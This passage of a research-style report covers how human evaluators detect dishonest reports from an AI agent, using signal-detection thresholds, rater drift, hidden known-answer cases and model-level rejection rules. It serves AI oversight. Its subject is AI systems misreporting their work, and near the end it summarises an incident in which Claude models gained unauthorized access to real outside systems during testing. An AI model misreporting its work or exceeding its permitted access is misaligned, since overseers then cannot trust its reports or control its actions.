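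Practice doesn't remove the problem. In *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020) had ten people, including three co-authors, judge thousands of tilted patterns with feedback after every answer. Eight of the ten adjusted too little to both base rates and payoffs. Rahnev and Denison find the same tendency in most studies, and it is usually worse for payoffs than for base rates. In some studies, the shortfall also grew as the odds became more extreme. That is worrying for the team, whose base rate and cost ratio are both far more extreme than 3 to 1.

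Suppose the team's cost ratio rose to 100, so that the best c was −1.11. Evaluators using that threshold would catch 97% of dishonest reports, and their errors would be as harmful as 766 false failures per 1,000 reports. Evaluators who started at the midpoint and moved a third of the way to that threshold would catch 87%, and their errors would be as harmful as 991 false failures.

At the current ratio of 20, the adjustments for the base rate and for costs nearly cancel out. If evaluators made three-quarters of the adjustment for the base rate but only a third of the adjustment for costs, their c would be 0.81, and they would pass 26 of the 50 dishonest reports instead of 11. Locke and colleagues tested a similar conflict, in which the less likely tilt was worth twice as much. Three of the ten people leaned too far toward the likelier tilt, but most stayed too close to the midpoint, so the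 team can't assume its evaluators would err toward passing too many reports.

### Why they stop short

One explanation is that people misjudge the odds, treating rare events as more common than they are and common ones as rarer. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, measured these distortions by having people choose between gambles, then gave the same people a detection task. Participants didn't move their thresholds far enough, even when the best threshold was calculated from their own distorted values. The best predictor of where a person set the threshold was how steeply their subjective gain rose at the midpoint, which suggests that people move the threshold while the benefit is obvious and stop when it becomes hard to notice. The benefit does shrink quickly. In the example with a cost ratio of 100,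 moving three-quarters of the way from the midpoint to the best threshold already brings 96% of the possible saving.

People may care about being right as well as about earning the most. This would explain why they respond less to payoffs than to base rates, since adjusting to a base rate makes them right more often and adjusting to a payoff makes them right less often. The team asks its evaluators to fail reports that are 95% likely to be honest, which many people would find hard. Fining them for errors may not help. Rahnev and Denison cite experiments in which people placed their threshold worse when wrong answers were penalized, even though the best threshold was the same.

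Overconfidence could contribute too. The formula for the best c divides by d′, so people who overestimate their discrimination will shift their threshold too little. At a cost ratio of 100, an evaluator with a d′ of 1.5 who believed it was 2.5 would choose a c of −0.66 instead of −1.11. But Locke and colleagues point out that overconfidence alone can't explain why some people adjust less to payoffs than to base rates.

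*Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a different model, in which people estimate the strongest and weakest evidence they will meet and set their threshold somewhere between the two. If evaluators do this, training them only on blatant lies would make them too lenient with subtle ones.

These explanations suggest a few remedies for a team that still wants verdicts. *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* cites several studies in which people used base rates more fully when they learned them from experience than when they read them as a number, so practice batches should contain dishonest reports in realistic proportions. The team could also have evaluators mark their cutoff on a scale. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, people adjusted their cutoff more fully when they set it directly than when they chose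 between two categories. Better evidence should also help. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, autistic and non-autistic participants alike fell further short of the best threshold when the images were fainter.

### What can go wrong with ratings

If evaluators give ratings, they don't need to shift their threshold, but the team shouldn't assume the ratings are accurate. Zheng and colleagues also asked people to report high confidence only when they were at least 75% sure. The median boundary for answers of "right" was at 0.73, but given how well those people could discriminate, it should have been at 2.00, so they were claiming to be 75% sure on much weaker evidence than that requires. If evaluators are this overconfident, a report they call 75% likely to be dishonest may be much less likely than that to be dishonest.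 The team should use the likelihood ratios from its known-answer reports instead of the words or percentages printed on the scale.

The stakes can also influence ratings that should reflect only the evidence. In the experiment by Locke and colleagues, payoffs should have affected people's answers but not their confidence in those answers. Many people became more confident in whichever answer paid more, while others ignored both payoffs and base rates when stating their confidence. The team should therefore not tell its raters the cost ratio. Raters may still guess the stakes from the job, so it's worth checking whether they rate similar known-answer reports as more suspicious when a customer database is involved. If they do, a stricter cutoff for database jobs would count the same harm twice.

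### Hawks and doves

Even with identical instructions, some evaluators are stricter than others. Medical examiners have long called the strict ones hawks and the lenient ones doves. In a British exam described in 1974, one examiner passed 46% of the 367 candidates he helped to assess, while 66% of the other candidates passed.

*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (2006) measured how much examiners differed in strictness in PACES, the clinical exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. It covered 10,145 candidates, 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks. Each candidate completed seven tasks, such as examining a patient's heart. Two examiners watched each task and marked it from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass) without conferring. Because both had seen the same candidate with the same patient, a consistent gap between their marks had to come from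 the examiners.

Differences between candidates accounted for 87% of the systematic variance in marks, differences in examiners' strictness for 12%, and differences between tasks for 1%. Strictness followed a bell curve, with most examiners near the middle rather than in separate strict and lenient groups. It was also fairly stable, since among examiners who had assessed at least 200 candidates, strictness in earlier exams correlated at 0.60 with strictness in later ones. More experienced examiners were slightly stricter, but the researchers couldn't tell whether experience made people stricter or stricter people examined more often.

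Correcting for examiners' strictness would have changed the result for only 4% of candidates, with 2.6% passing instead of failing and 1.5% failing instead of passing. But each candidate received 14 marks from ten examiners, so differences in strictness largely averaged out. This averaging can't happen when only one evaluator reads a report.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient evaluators

The researchers used a method called many-facet Rasch modelling. It treats each mark as the combined result of several factors, or facets, and estimates all of them together:

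ln [P / (1 − P)] = ability − task difficulty − height of the mark − examiner strictness

P is the probability that the candidate gets the higher of two neighboring marks. All the terms are on the same log-odds scale, on which examiners' strictness had a standard deviation of 0.33. A candidate with a 50% chance of a pass rather than a fail from an average examiner would have a 42% chance with an examiner one standard deviation stricter and a 58% chance with one who was one standard deviation more lenient.

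When the model is applied to the team, a report's suspiciousness replaces the candidate's ability. Suppose evaluators A and B judge the same reports and disagree on 60 of them, with A failing 45 that B passes and B failing 15 that A passes. The model estimates that A is stricter by ln(45/15), or about 1.1, so A has a 75% chance of failing a report that B is equally likely to pass or fail. Reports on which they agree don't affect this estimate. If B is stricter than C by 0.4, then A is stricter than C by 1.5, even if A and C never judged the same report.

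These comparisons work only if a chain of shared cases connects all the evaluators. In the exam, data from three consecutive rounds were enough to connect the examiners, but one pair of rounds left 19 separate groups that couldn't be compared with each other. The team can avoid this by changing who is paired with whom or by giving everyone the same small batch of cases. It also needs many judgments from each person. The standard error of an examiner's estimated strictness was 0.19 after 50 candidates, more than half the standard deviation between examiners, and 0.09 after 200.

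Evaluators shouldn't try to correct their own strictness while the team is adjusting for it, because statistics can remove a constant bias but not one that keeps changing. The researchers make this point about examiners. The model assumes that evaluators differ only in strictness, so it doesn't account for someone who is harsh only on certain kinds of report or who can't tell honest reports from dishonest ones. It also measures strictness only relative to other evaluators. If everyone were too lenient, the adjusted results would be too, and the team could detect this only with known-answer reports.

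The researchers suggest pairing strict examiners with lenient ones instead of adjusting marks, though they didn't test this and weren't sure it would be practical. Pairing should work in an exam that adds up marks, because the strict examiner's low mark offsets the lenient examiner's high one. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the result depends on how the team settles disagreements.

### Combining two evaluators

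The team could fail a report if either evaluator objects, or only if both do. If C₁ and C₂ are the evaluators' catch rates, F₁ and F₂ are their false-failure rates, and their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

| Rule | Catch rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fail if either objects | 1 − (1 − C₁)(1 − C₂) | 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) |
| Fail only if both object | C₁ × C₂ | F₁ × F₂ |

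Neither rule balances a strict evaluator against a lenient one. For example, the strict evaluator might have a c of −1 and the lenient one a c of +1, both with a d′ of 1.5. If either can fail a report, the pair catches 98% of dishonest reports and fails 61% of honest ones, almost the same as the strict evaluator alone. If both must fail it, the pair catches 39% of dishonest reports and fails 2% of honest ones, much like the lenient evaluator alone.

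The team could also average the evaluators' suspicion ratings. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compares these ways of combining two judges. With equal weights and independent errors, the average has a d′ of (d′₁ + d′₂)/√2, which is 2.12 for two evaluators at 1.5. If one evaluator is much weaker, an equally weighted average can be worse than the better evaluator alone. For example, evaluators with d′ values of 2 and 0.5 have a combined d′ of only 1.77, so the better one should get more weight.

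Two evaluators' errors are rarely independent, because the same smooth explanation can reassure both. The next table covers 1,000 reports, with both evaluators' thresholds at the midpoint. "Shared" means that their levels of suspicion have a correlation of 0.5 among honest reports and also among dishonest ones.

| Rule | Errors | False passes | False failures | Total cost at a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
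| One evaluator | | 11 | 215 | 442 |
| Fail if either objects | Independent | 3 | 382 | 433 |
| Fail if either objects | Shared | 5 | 331 | 436 |
| Fail only if both object | Independent | 20 | 49 | 451 |
| Fail only if both object | Shared | 17 | 99 | 448 |
| Average their suspicion | Independent | 7 | 137 | 282 |
| Average their suspicion | Shared | 10 | 184 | 377 |

Adding a second evaluator under either voting rule barely changes the total cost, because it mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other, unless the team also resets the individual thresholds. If either evaluator can fail a report, each should be more lenient, with a c of about 0.5, which lowers the cost to 351 when their errors are independent. Averaging does better because it uses how suspicious each evaluator is, not just whether they would pass or fail the report, but it saves only 80 hours per 1,000 reports. A second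 reading of every report is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than about five minutes, though the team could save time by escalating only the doubtful ones.

Shared errors remove much of the benefit of a second evaluator. When either evaluator can fail a report, shared errors raise the share of dishonest reports that get past both from 5% to 10%. If the two evaluators made exactly the same errors, the second would add nothing. The team can check for shared errors by comparing the share of known dishonest reports that both evaluators miss with the product of their individual miss rates. It can make errors more independent by keeping evaluators from conferring, as the medical exam did, and by giving them different evidence, such as the report for one and the code for the other.

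The team should combine two evaluators' opinions itself instead of showing one evaluator the other's. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether images contained more orange or blue dots, with help from an automated aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven models of how two judges might combine their opinions, from ideal weighting to settling disagreements by a coin toss. People's performance was closest to the two least efficient models, whether the aid gave only an answer or also showed how strong its evidence was.

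If evaluators' errors are independent, the team can combine their ratings by multiplying the likelihood ratios. Suppose two evaluators use the scale the same way as the evaluator in the earlier example, and they give a report a 4 and a 2. Multiplying the likelihood ratios, 3.2 and 0.59, gives 1.9. At a base rate of 5%, the report then has a 9% chance of being dishonest, so it fails at a cost ratio of 20. A report rated 3 and 2 has a 4.2% chance, so it passes. If the evaluators tend to make the same errors, multiplying exaggerates the evidence, and the team should instead calculate likelihood ratios for pairs of ratings directly from known-answer reports.

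### How the screen moves the threshold

An AI assistant can also move evaluators' thresholds. In the word puzzles that Benk and Miller set, people who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, which means a lower c. This was also true of a group that had both a recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives:

| What the AI provided | Change in c compared with no AI |
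|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation and an explanation | −0.34 |
| A recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, without a recommendation | −0.09, not significant |

Part of the shift developed during the experiment. People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their threshold between the ten practice puzzles and the ten test puzzles, while those who had no AI or only the exploration tools did not. People took longer without a recommendation, spending 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the tools compared with 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone.

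Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but whether it was harmful depends on the best threshold for the task. The baseline c in their analysis was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations made them less reluctant.

A similar shift would make the team's results somewhat worse, because its threshold is already close to the best one. If an assistant that flags dishonest reports lowered c from 0 to −0.34, evaluators would catch 43 dishonest reports instead of 39 but wrongly fail 324 honest ones instead of 215. An assistant that looked for signs of honesty might raise c and lead evaluators to pass more dishonest reports, though the experiment didn't test this. The team can limit the assistant's influence by having evaluators record a rating before they see its recommendation. It should also retest evaluators on known-answer reports whenever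 the screen changes.

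## Checking whether evaluators' standards drift

Once evaluators apply the right threshold, the team has to make sure they keep applying it, because their threshold can shift over weeks or years even when the instructions and the screen stay the same. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, describes drift in exam marking as raters unintentionally redefining their standards over time. One known cause is a change in how often people see what they are looking for. This matters for AI evaluation because developers are trying to make dishonest reports rarer.

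### Two opposite effects of rarity

In a 2007 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and other psychologists, people searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed a far larger share of the weapons when 2% of the bags contained one than when half did. According to Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, this was mainly because people's threshold shifted, so they needed stronger evidence to report a weapon when weapons were rare. The same shift in someone judging AI reports would make their threshold more lenient.

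Many other experiments have had similar results. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Rarity made people report fewer targets but had no reliable effect on d′. The average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but this unit reflects how much people differ from one another, so the figure isn't a change in c. The true average may be lower, because smaller studies found bigger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was not reliably smaller among radiologists and security officers than among novices. Lyu and colleagues note that people also miss more signals when signals are rare in vigilance tasks, where they watch for occasional signals over a long period.

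Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite effect. They showed students 1,000 dots in shades from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

The same thing happened with more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare, students began to see more of the neutral faces as threatening. In another study, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected short proposals for experiments. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy for itching.

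Levari and colleagues also tried to prevent the effect, but only with the dots. Students still widened their idea of blue when they were warned that blue dots would become less common or told to be consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer dots blue.

### How feedback changes the direction

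The people searching luggage learned after each answer whether they were right, while the students judging dots never did. Lyu and colleagues, including Levari and Wolfe, tested whether this explained the difference. In their first experiment, they analyzed the answers of 51 people who each judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. After the first 200, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% without participants being told. People then called fewer dots blue if they were getting feedback and more if they weren't. Their d′ barely changed.

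A second experiment, with 48 people judging rounded and bumpy shapes, mostly gave the same result. In two conditions d′ fell slightly when targets became rare, for example from 2.59 to 2.33. People who had just finished the part with feedback did not widen their category when the feedback stopped, and seemed to keep the threshold they had learned.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people pay attention to. Without feedback, someone may notice that they keep answering no, suspect that they have become too reluctant to say yes, and compensate by saying yes more often. With feedback, they see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most items aren't targets, so they become more reluctant to say yes.

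The effect with feedback is better supported than the effect without it. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a T among Ls. Without feedback, the 98 participants raised more false alarms when the T was rare, as Levari's results would suggest. But Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and cancer cells in which removing feedback stopped people from reporting fewer targets but did not reliably make them report more. Lyu and colleagues mention a similar result for fingerprint examiners.

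### What this predicts for an improving AI

Suppose the developer improves the team's agent until only 1% of its reports are dishonest. Evaluators who learn after each verdict whether they were right will probably become more lenient. Those who get no feedback will probably keep the same standard or become stricter, and might begin to fail reports for vague wording that they used to accept.

At a cost ratio of 20, evaluators should become more lenient when the base rate falls from 5% to 1%, because the best c rises from −0.03 to 1.07. The team should therefore compare its evaluators with a recalculated target instead of last year's c. At the new target, errors would be as bad as 159 false failures per 1,000 reports. That figure would be 270 if the evaluators stayed at the midpoint and 353 if they drifted to a c of −0.3.

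Even a small drift toward strictness could hide the agent's improvement. The team fails 254 of 1,000 reports when 5% are dishonest and the threshold is at the midpoint. If the share of dishonest reports fell to 1% and the threshold became stricter by 0.07, the team would still fail 254, because most of the reports it fails are honest. Levari and colleagues warn that people working to reduce a problem may not notice their own success for a similar reason.

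Evaluators may get feedback on only some of their verdicts. If a colleague checks every failed report against the log and tells the evaluators the results, they will learn that 215 of the 254 reports they failed were honest, but they won't hear about the 11 dishonest reports they passed. This feedback could plausibly make them more lenient even if the agent didn't change. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses had the reverse effect and made them readier to report a target. Lyu and colleagues point out that the effects of incomplete feedback are unknown.

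These predictions are extrapolated from experiments in which nobody judged an AI and most participants judged simple images hundreds of times in one session. Evaluators read long reports over months and can refer to a written definition of dishonesty. The ethics proposals are the closest comparison, but none was longer than 37 words. The experiments are a reason to watch for drift, but the team can't use them to decide how much to correct in advance.

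### Drift over months and years

Studies of exam marking cover longer periods. Park reviews several in which examiners' strictness changed, including one in which it was different on each of seven marking days.

In the largest study here, *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) analyzed the speaking section of Finland's national language tests from 2009 to 2019, with 45 rating sessions, 104 raters and 59,899 examinees. The raters as a group became somewhat more lenient. Comparing evaluators with one another wouldn't reveal a drift that they all share. Ratings also depended on who the lead examiner was and whether raters trained and rated on site or remotely. An evaluation team should therefore recheck its threshold when it gets a new leader or moves to remote work.

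Individual raters can also change in different ways. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, studied the marking of a 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American students take for college credit. During the marking, some raters' accuracy changed, and others began to use the scale's categories differently. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* followed the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that their individual strictness and consistency changed over time. Strict examiners in the British medical exam tended to stay strict, but the team shouldn't assume that an old estimate of someone's strictness still holds.

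In Park's simulations, changes in raters' strictness had little effect on how accurately essays were classified, while changes in discrimination reduced accuracy more. But Park used a statistical model that estimates each rater's thresholds and adjusts for them. A team that relies on raw verdicts makes no such adjustment, so a change in strictness will directly change which reports pass.

### When researchers rated the same idea twice

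A direct way to check for drift is to have people judge the same case twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, did this with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea from a recent paper in their field. In a second round, typically about three weeks later, they again rated six AI ideas, along with the same human idea. Nobody told them that one idea would be repeated.

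Despite its title, the study shows noise more clearly than drift in one direction. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could easily be chance. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating both times.

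The noise lowers d′ even if the average doesn't change. If an evaluator finds the same report suspicious one week and acceptable the next, some of the variation on the scale of suspicion comes from the evaluator. The noise also makes drift hard to detect. With changes this variable, a team would need about 75 repeated ratings to estimate the average shift to within half a point.

Zhang, Wang and Chen also show how drift could look like progress. Between the two rounds, they adjusted their AI system to choose ideas that matched the researchers' first ratings. The AI ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher. But after they subtracted the change in each researcher's rating of the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The corrected result doesn't support the apparent gain, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the interval includes 0.29.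 With only one repeated idea per person, the correction added a lot of noise. The method would work better with several repeated cases for each evaluator.

### Hidden known-answer cases

Airport security already monitors people who look for rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system many countries require that inserts an artificial weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots the weapon, the system immediately explains that it was a test. In the American version, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

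The team can do something similar by mixing known-answer reports into ordinary work. It shouldn't label them as tests, because evaluators who recognize a test may read more carefully. Each month, the team calculates c and d′ for each evaluator, then averages each measure across evaluators. It also needs some new cases every month, since people will eventually remember the old ones.

It should also keep a small set of anchor cases that evaluators judge again at long intervals. Because the reports are identical each time, a change in the verdicts can't be due to differences between reports. The anchors should include plenty of borderline reports, whose verdicts are most likely to change when the threshold moves. Evaluators will pass an obviously honest report and fail a blatant lie at almost any threshold.

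Inserted cases can affect the people they are meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had people look for rare letters in images and added images that always contained one. In one experiment with 81 people, most of the added images showed the same letter, and detection of that letter in ordinary images rose from 71% to 79%. Detection of the letter that the added images rarely showed rose only from 67% to 70%, which could be chance. If all the team's known-answer lies were about skipped tests, evaluators might get better at spotting skipped tests without catching more of the other lies. The catch rate on the inserted cases would then overstate how well evaluators catch lies in general.

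Inserted cases also change how common dishonesty seems. If the team judges 1,000 real reports a month and adds 100 honest and 100 dishonest known-answer reports, the share of dishonest reports rises from 5% to 12.5%. To avoid this, the team could add 200 honest reports and only 10 dishonest ones. It could still use the 200 honest reports to estimate how far the threshold is from the honest peak, with a standard error of about 0.1, but it would have to combine the dishonest cases over many months to get a good estimate of d′.

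The main use of inserted cases is to measure drift, rather than to improve evaluators' work. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people screen each image.

### When to act

The measured c will change slightly every month by chance. With 100 known-answer reports of each kind, a d′ of 1.5 and a c near 0, the standard error of c is about 0.1, half that of d′. The team should therefore decide in advance how far c may move from its target before someone investigates.

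A limit of three standard errors, or 0.3 on either side, would produce a false alarm about once in 370 months. In the first month, a drift of 0.5 would cross it about 97% of the time, but a drift of 0.2 only about 16% of the time. Averaging four months of results halves the standard error, so the team can look for smaller drifts that persist. With a limit of two standard errors, the team would catch these sooner, but if it tracked ten evaluators separately, it would get five or six false alarms a year.

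The limit should also reflect what drift costs. At a cost ratio of 100, the best c is −1.11, and moving away from it has these effects per 1,000 reports:

| Drift | False passes | False failures | Total cost | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 stricter | 0.5 | 764 | 810 | 6% |
| None | 1.6 | 608 | 766 | |
| 0.25 more lenient | 2.7 | 515 | 786 | 3% |
| 0.5 more lenient | 4.4 | 421 | 858 | 12% |
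| 1 more lenient | 9.8 | 247 | 1,226 | 60% |

A lenient drift of 0.5 nearly triples the number of false passes, but the total harm from errors rises by only about 12% because the team also fails 187 fewer honest reports. If the team has underestimated the harm of a false pass, the true increase is larger. Small drifts do little harm, so the team doesn't need to retrain evaluators over a change of 0.1.

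Lenient drift is also harder to notice, because it speeds up the work and the extra false passes may go unnoticed for months. If evaluators become too strict, the queue of failed reports grows and people complain about the delays.

At such a strict threshold, c is harder to measure because evaluators miss only about 3 of the 100 known dishonest reports. The standard error rises to 0.14, so a limit of three standard errors is about 0.42. A drift of 0.5 toward leniency would exceed this limit in the first month only about three-quarters of the time. The team could use a tighter limit and accept more false alarms, or test its evaluators on more dishonest reports.

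The team also needs a limit for d′, whose standard error is twice as large. With 100 reports of each kind, a single month's d′ would have to fall by about 0.6 to cross a limit of three standard errors. To detect smaller losses of discrimination, the team will need to combine several months of results.

### Bringing the threshold back

If evaluators give ratings, the team can correct for drift without retraining them. It can calculate new likelihood ratios from recent known-answer cases and move the cutoff to match, including for reports made since the drift began.

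Evaluators who give verdicts need practice with feedback, and the mix of cases should depend on which way they have drifted. The luggage experiments provide evidence on correcting lenient drift. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed weapons, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was interrupting the long stretches in which weapons were rare with short bursts in which weapons were common and people received feedback. People then detected more weapons but also raised more false alarms, as they would with a stricter threshold.

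Becker and colleagues tested the same idea with letters. Participants searched images, 10% of which contained the target. Halfway through, the researchers inserted 50 images with feedback, and half of these contained the target. People then found more of the rare targets, and the false alarm rate stayed very low. The letters were easy to tell apart, so the team should expect false failures among its reports to be more common than false alarms were in this study.

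A team whose evaluators have become too lenient could give them a practice batch in which half the reports are dishonest. If they have become too strict, a batch with a realistic share of dishonest reports would be more suitable, because feedback makes people more reluctant to report a rare target. Nobody has tested either method on people evaluating AI. A practice batch could push the threshold too far the other way, so the team should check the result on new reports already known to be honest or dishonest.

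If d′ has fallen, moving the threshold won't restore it. Evaluators may be tired or rushed, or they may have lost access to some evidence. The team can check for tiredness by comparing results on known-answer cases from the beginning and end of a session.

### Telling drift from a change in the AI

If the team is failing more reports than before, the agent may have become less honest, or the evaluators may have become stricter. The number of failures could also stay the same even though a new version of the agent lies more often, because its lies may be harder to spot.

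The team can distinguish these possibilities with three kinds of evidence: a fixed set of old known-answer reports, a set of known-answer reports from the new version, and log checks on a random sample of current reports. The table starts with a base rate of 5%, a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold at the midpoint:

| What changed | Reports failed in 1,000 | Catch rate, old set | Catch rate, new set | False-failure rate, both sets | Dishonest share in log checks |
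|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 254 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 5% |
| The agent is dishonest twice as often | 281 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 10% |
| Evaluators are stricter by 0.1 | 285 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 5% |
| Lies are harder to spot (d′ of 1.0) | 245 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 5% |

The number of failed reports is almost useless for telling the first two changes apart. The team fails 27 more reports if dishonesty doubles and 31 more if its standards become slightly stricter. If the lies become harder to spot, the team fails slightly fewer reports, which could look like an improvement in the agent.

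The reports in the old set stay the same, so it shows whether the evaluators have changed. The new set shows whether they can still catch this version's lies. If the catch rate falls only on the new set and the false-failure rate holds steady, the lies have become harder to spot. The value of c will then look more lenient, even though the evaluators' standard hasn't changed.

Known-answer sets can't show how often the agent is dishonest, because the team chose how many dishonest reports to include. The team needs the log checks for that, and they also protect against drifts too small for the monthly test to detect. A drift of 0.1 toward strictness is only about one standard error of c, but it adds more failures than doubling the agent's rate of dishonesty would. But the log checks would have to cover more than 400 reports from each period to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a base rate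 of 5% from one of 10%.

If the team has no known-answer cases from earlier periods, it can mix a random sample of old reports with new ones and have evaluators judge them all without knowing the dates. Suppose evaluators failed 25% of reports last year and fail 29% of this year's. If they now fail 29% of last year's reports too, their standards have probably changed. If they still fail 25% of last year's reports, this year's reports are different. The team may need to rejudge 1,000 or more old reports to be confident about a gap of four percentage points. The comparison won't work if the team has revised its definition of dishonesty since the old reports were first judged.

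Even a clear difference between old and new reports doesn't prove that the agent has become less honest. The new version may describe honest work more vaguely, which would make evaluators more suspicious of true reports. The team should check a random sample of both old and new reports against the logs before blaming the agent.

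## Moving from judged cases to a verdict on the model

A threshold that evaluators apply consistently determines what happens to each report. The team also has to decide whether to keep using the agent that wrote the reports. That decision requires a second threshold for how many failures are too many, which can't be derived from the first.

### How many failures to allow

The simplest rule, rejecting any model with a failed report, would reject almost every model judged on many reports, however honest. At the team's best threshold, evaluators fail 24% of honest reports, so a model that never lies has a 0.76 chance of passing each time. Its chance of passing 100 times in a row is 0.76¹⁰⁰, or roughly one in a trillion.

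The team could allow some failures. An honest model will average 24 in 100 reports, and chance will usually keep the number between 16 and 32. Suppose the team rejects any model with more than 30:

| Share of reports that are dishonest | Average failures in 100 reports | Chance that the team rejects the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 7% |
| 5% | 27 | 19% |
| 20% | 35 | 82% |

With this limit, the team rejects most models that lie in 20% of their reports, but accepts about 80% of those that lie in 5%. Judging more reports reduces these errors slowly. With 1,000 reports and a limit halfway between the averages for honest models and for models that lie in 5% of their reports, the team would still reject about one in six of the honest models and accept about one in six of the others.

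Even an unlimited number of reports would not distinguish the model that lies 5% of the time from an honest model whose vague writing led evaluators to fail 27% of its reports.

### Confirming failures before counting them

The team can avoid most of these problems by checking every failed report against the log and counting only the confirmed lies. A model that never lies then has a count of zero. A model that lies in 5% of its reports averages about four confirmed lies in 100 reports and has only a 2% chance of having none. The checks take about 13 hours, at half an hour for each failed report.

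Confirmation removes false failures but not false passes. Evaluators still miss 22% of the lies, so the team should divide the number of confirmed lies by the catch rate of 78% before estimating how often the model lies. This is a simpler version of the correction for imperfect judges. If lies are rare, the team may not confirm any. A model that lies in 1% of its reports has a 46% chance of getting through 100 reports with no confirmed lie.

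The log check has to be very accurate if one confirmed lie is enough to reject a model. If the person checking the logs wrongly confirmed 1% of the honest reports that evaluators had failed, an honest model would have a 21% chance of at least one "confirmed" lie in 100 reports. A second person should therefore review the few confirmed cases before the team acts on them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a far larger, two-stage search. During cybersecurity tests, some Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.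 The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. The number of flags did not measure misbehaviour, because a flag meant only that a model might have been online.

A second stage can confirm only the incidents that the first stage finds. Anthropic's original scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan missed, which Anthropic found only while gathering material for an outside evaluator. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so they are weaker evidence about how often Claude would do this elsewhere than four unrelated incidents would be.

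### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the team tests a new model and confirms no failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a result like this should change someone's mind. Red-team evaluations are tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the harm rate is the share of prompts on which they succeed.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the model is unacceptable, with a harm rate of p, or it is acceptable, with a lower rate, which in the main examples is half of p. A clean result on n prompts has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ under the first hypothesis and (1 − p/2)ⁿ under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

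likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

As with a single report, releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the prior odds that it is unacceptable, multiplied by this ratio, are at most 1 to L, where L is the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. The clean result therefore has to satisfy:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

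With a cost ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less. If p is 1 in 100, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, which is only slightly below 1, and it takes 915 of them to reach 0.01. The middle column of this table gives Kaur's results for even odds, and the other two apply the same formula to different starting beliefs:

| Harm rate if the model is unacceptable | Clean prompts needed, 10% prior chance it is unacceptable | 50% prior chance | 90% prior chance |
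|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 478 | 915 | 1,351 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,813 | 9,204 | 13,595 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 48,156 | 92,097 | 136,038 |

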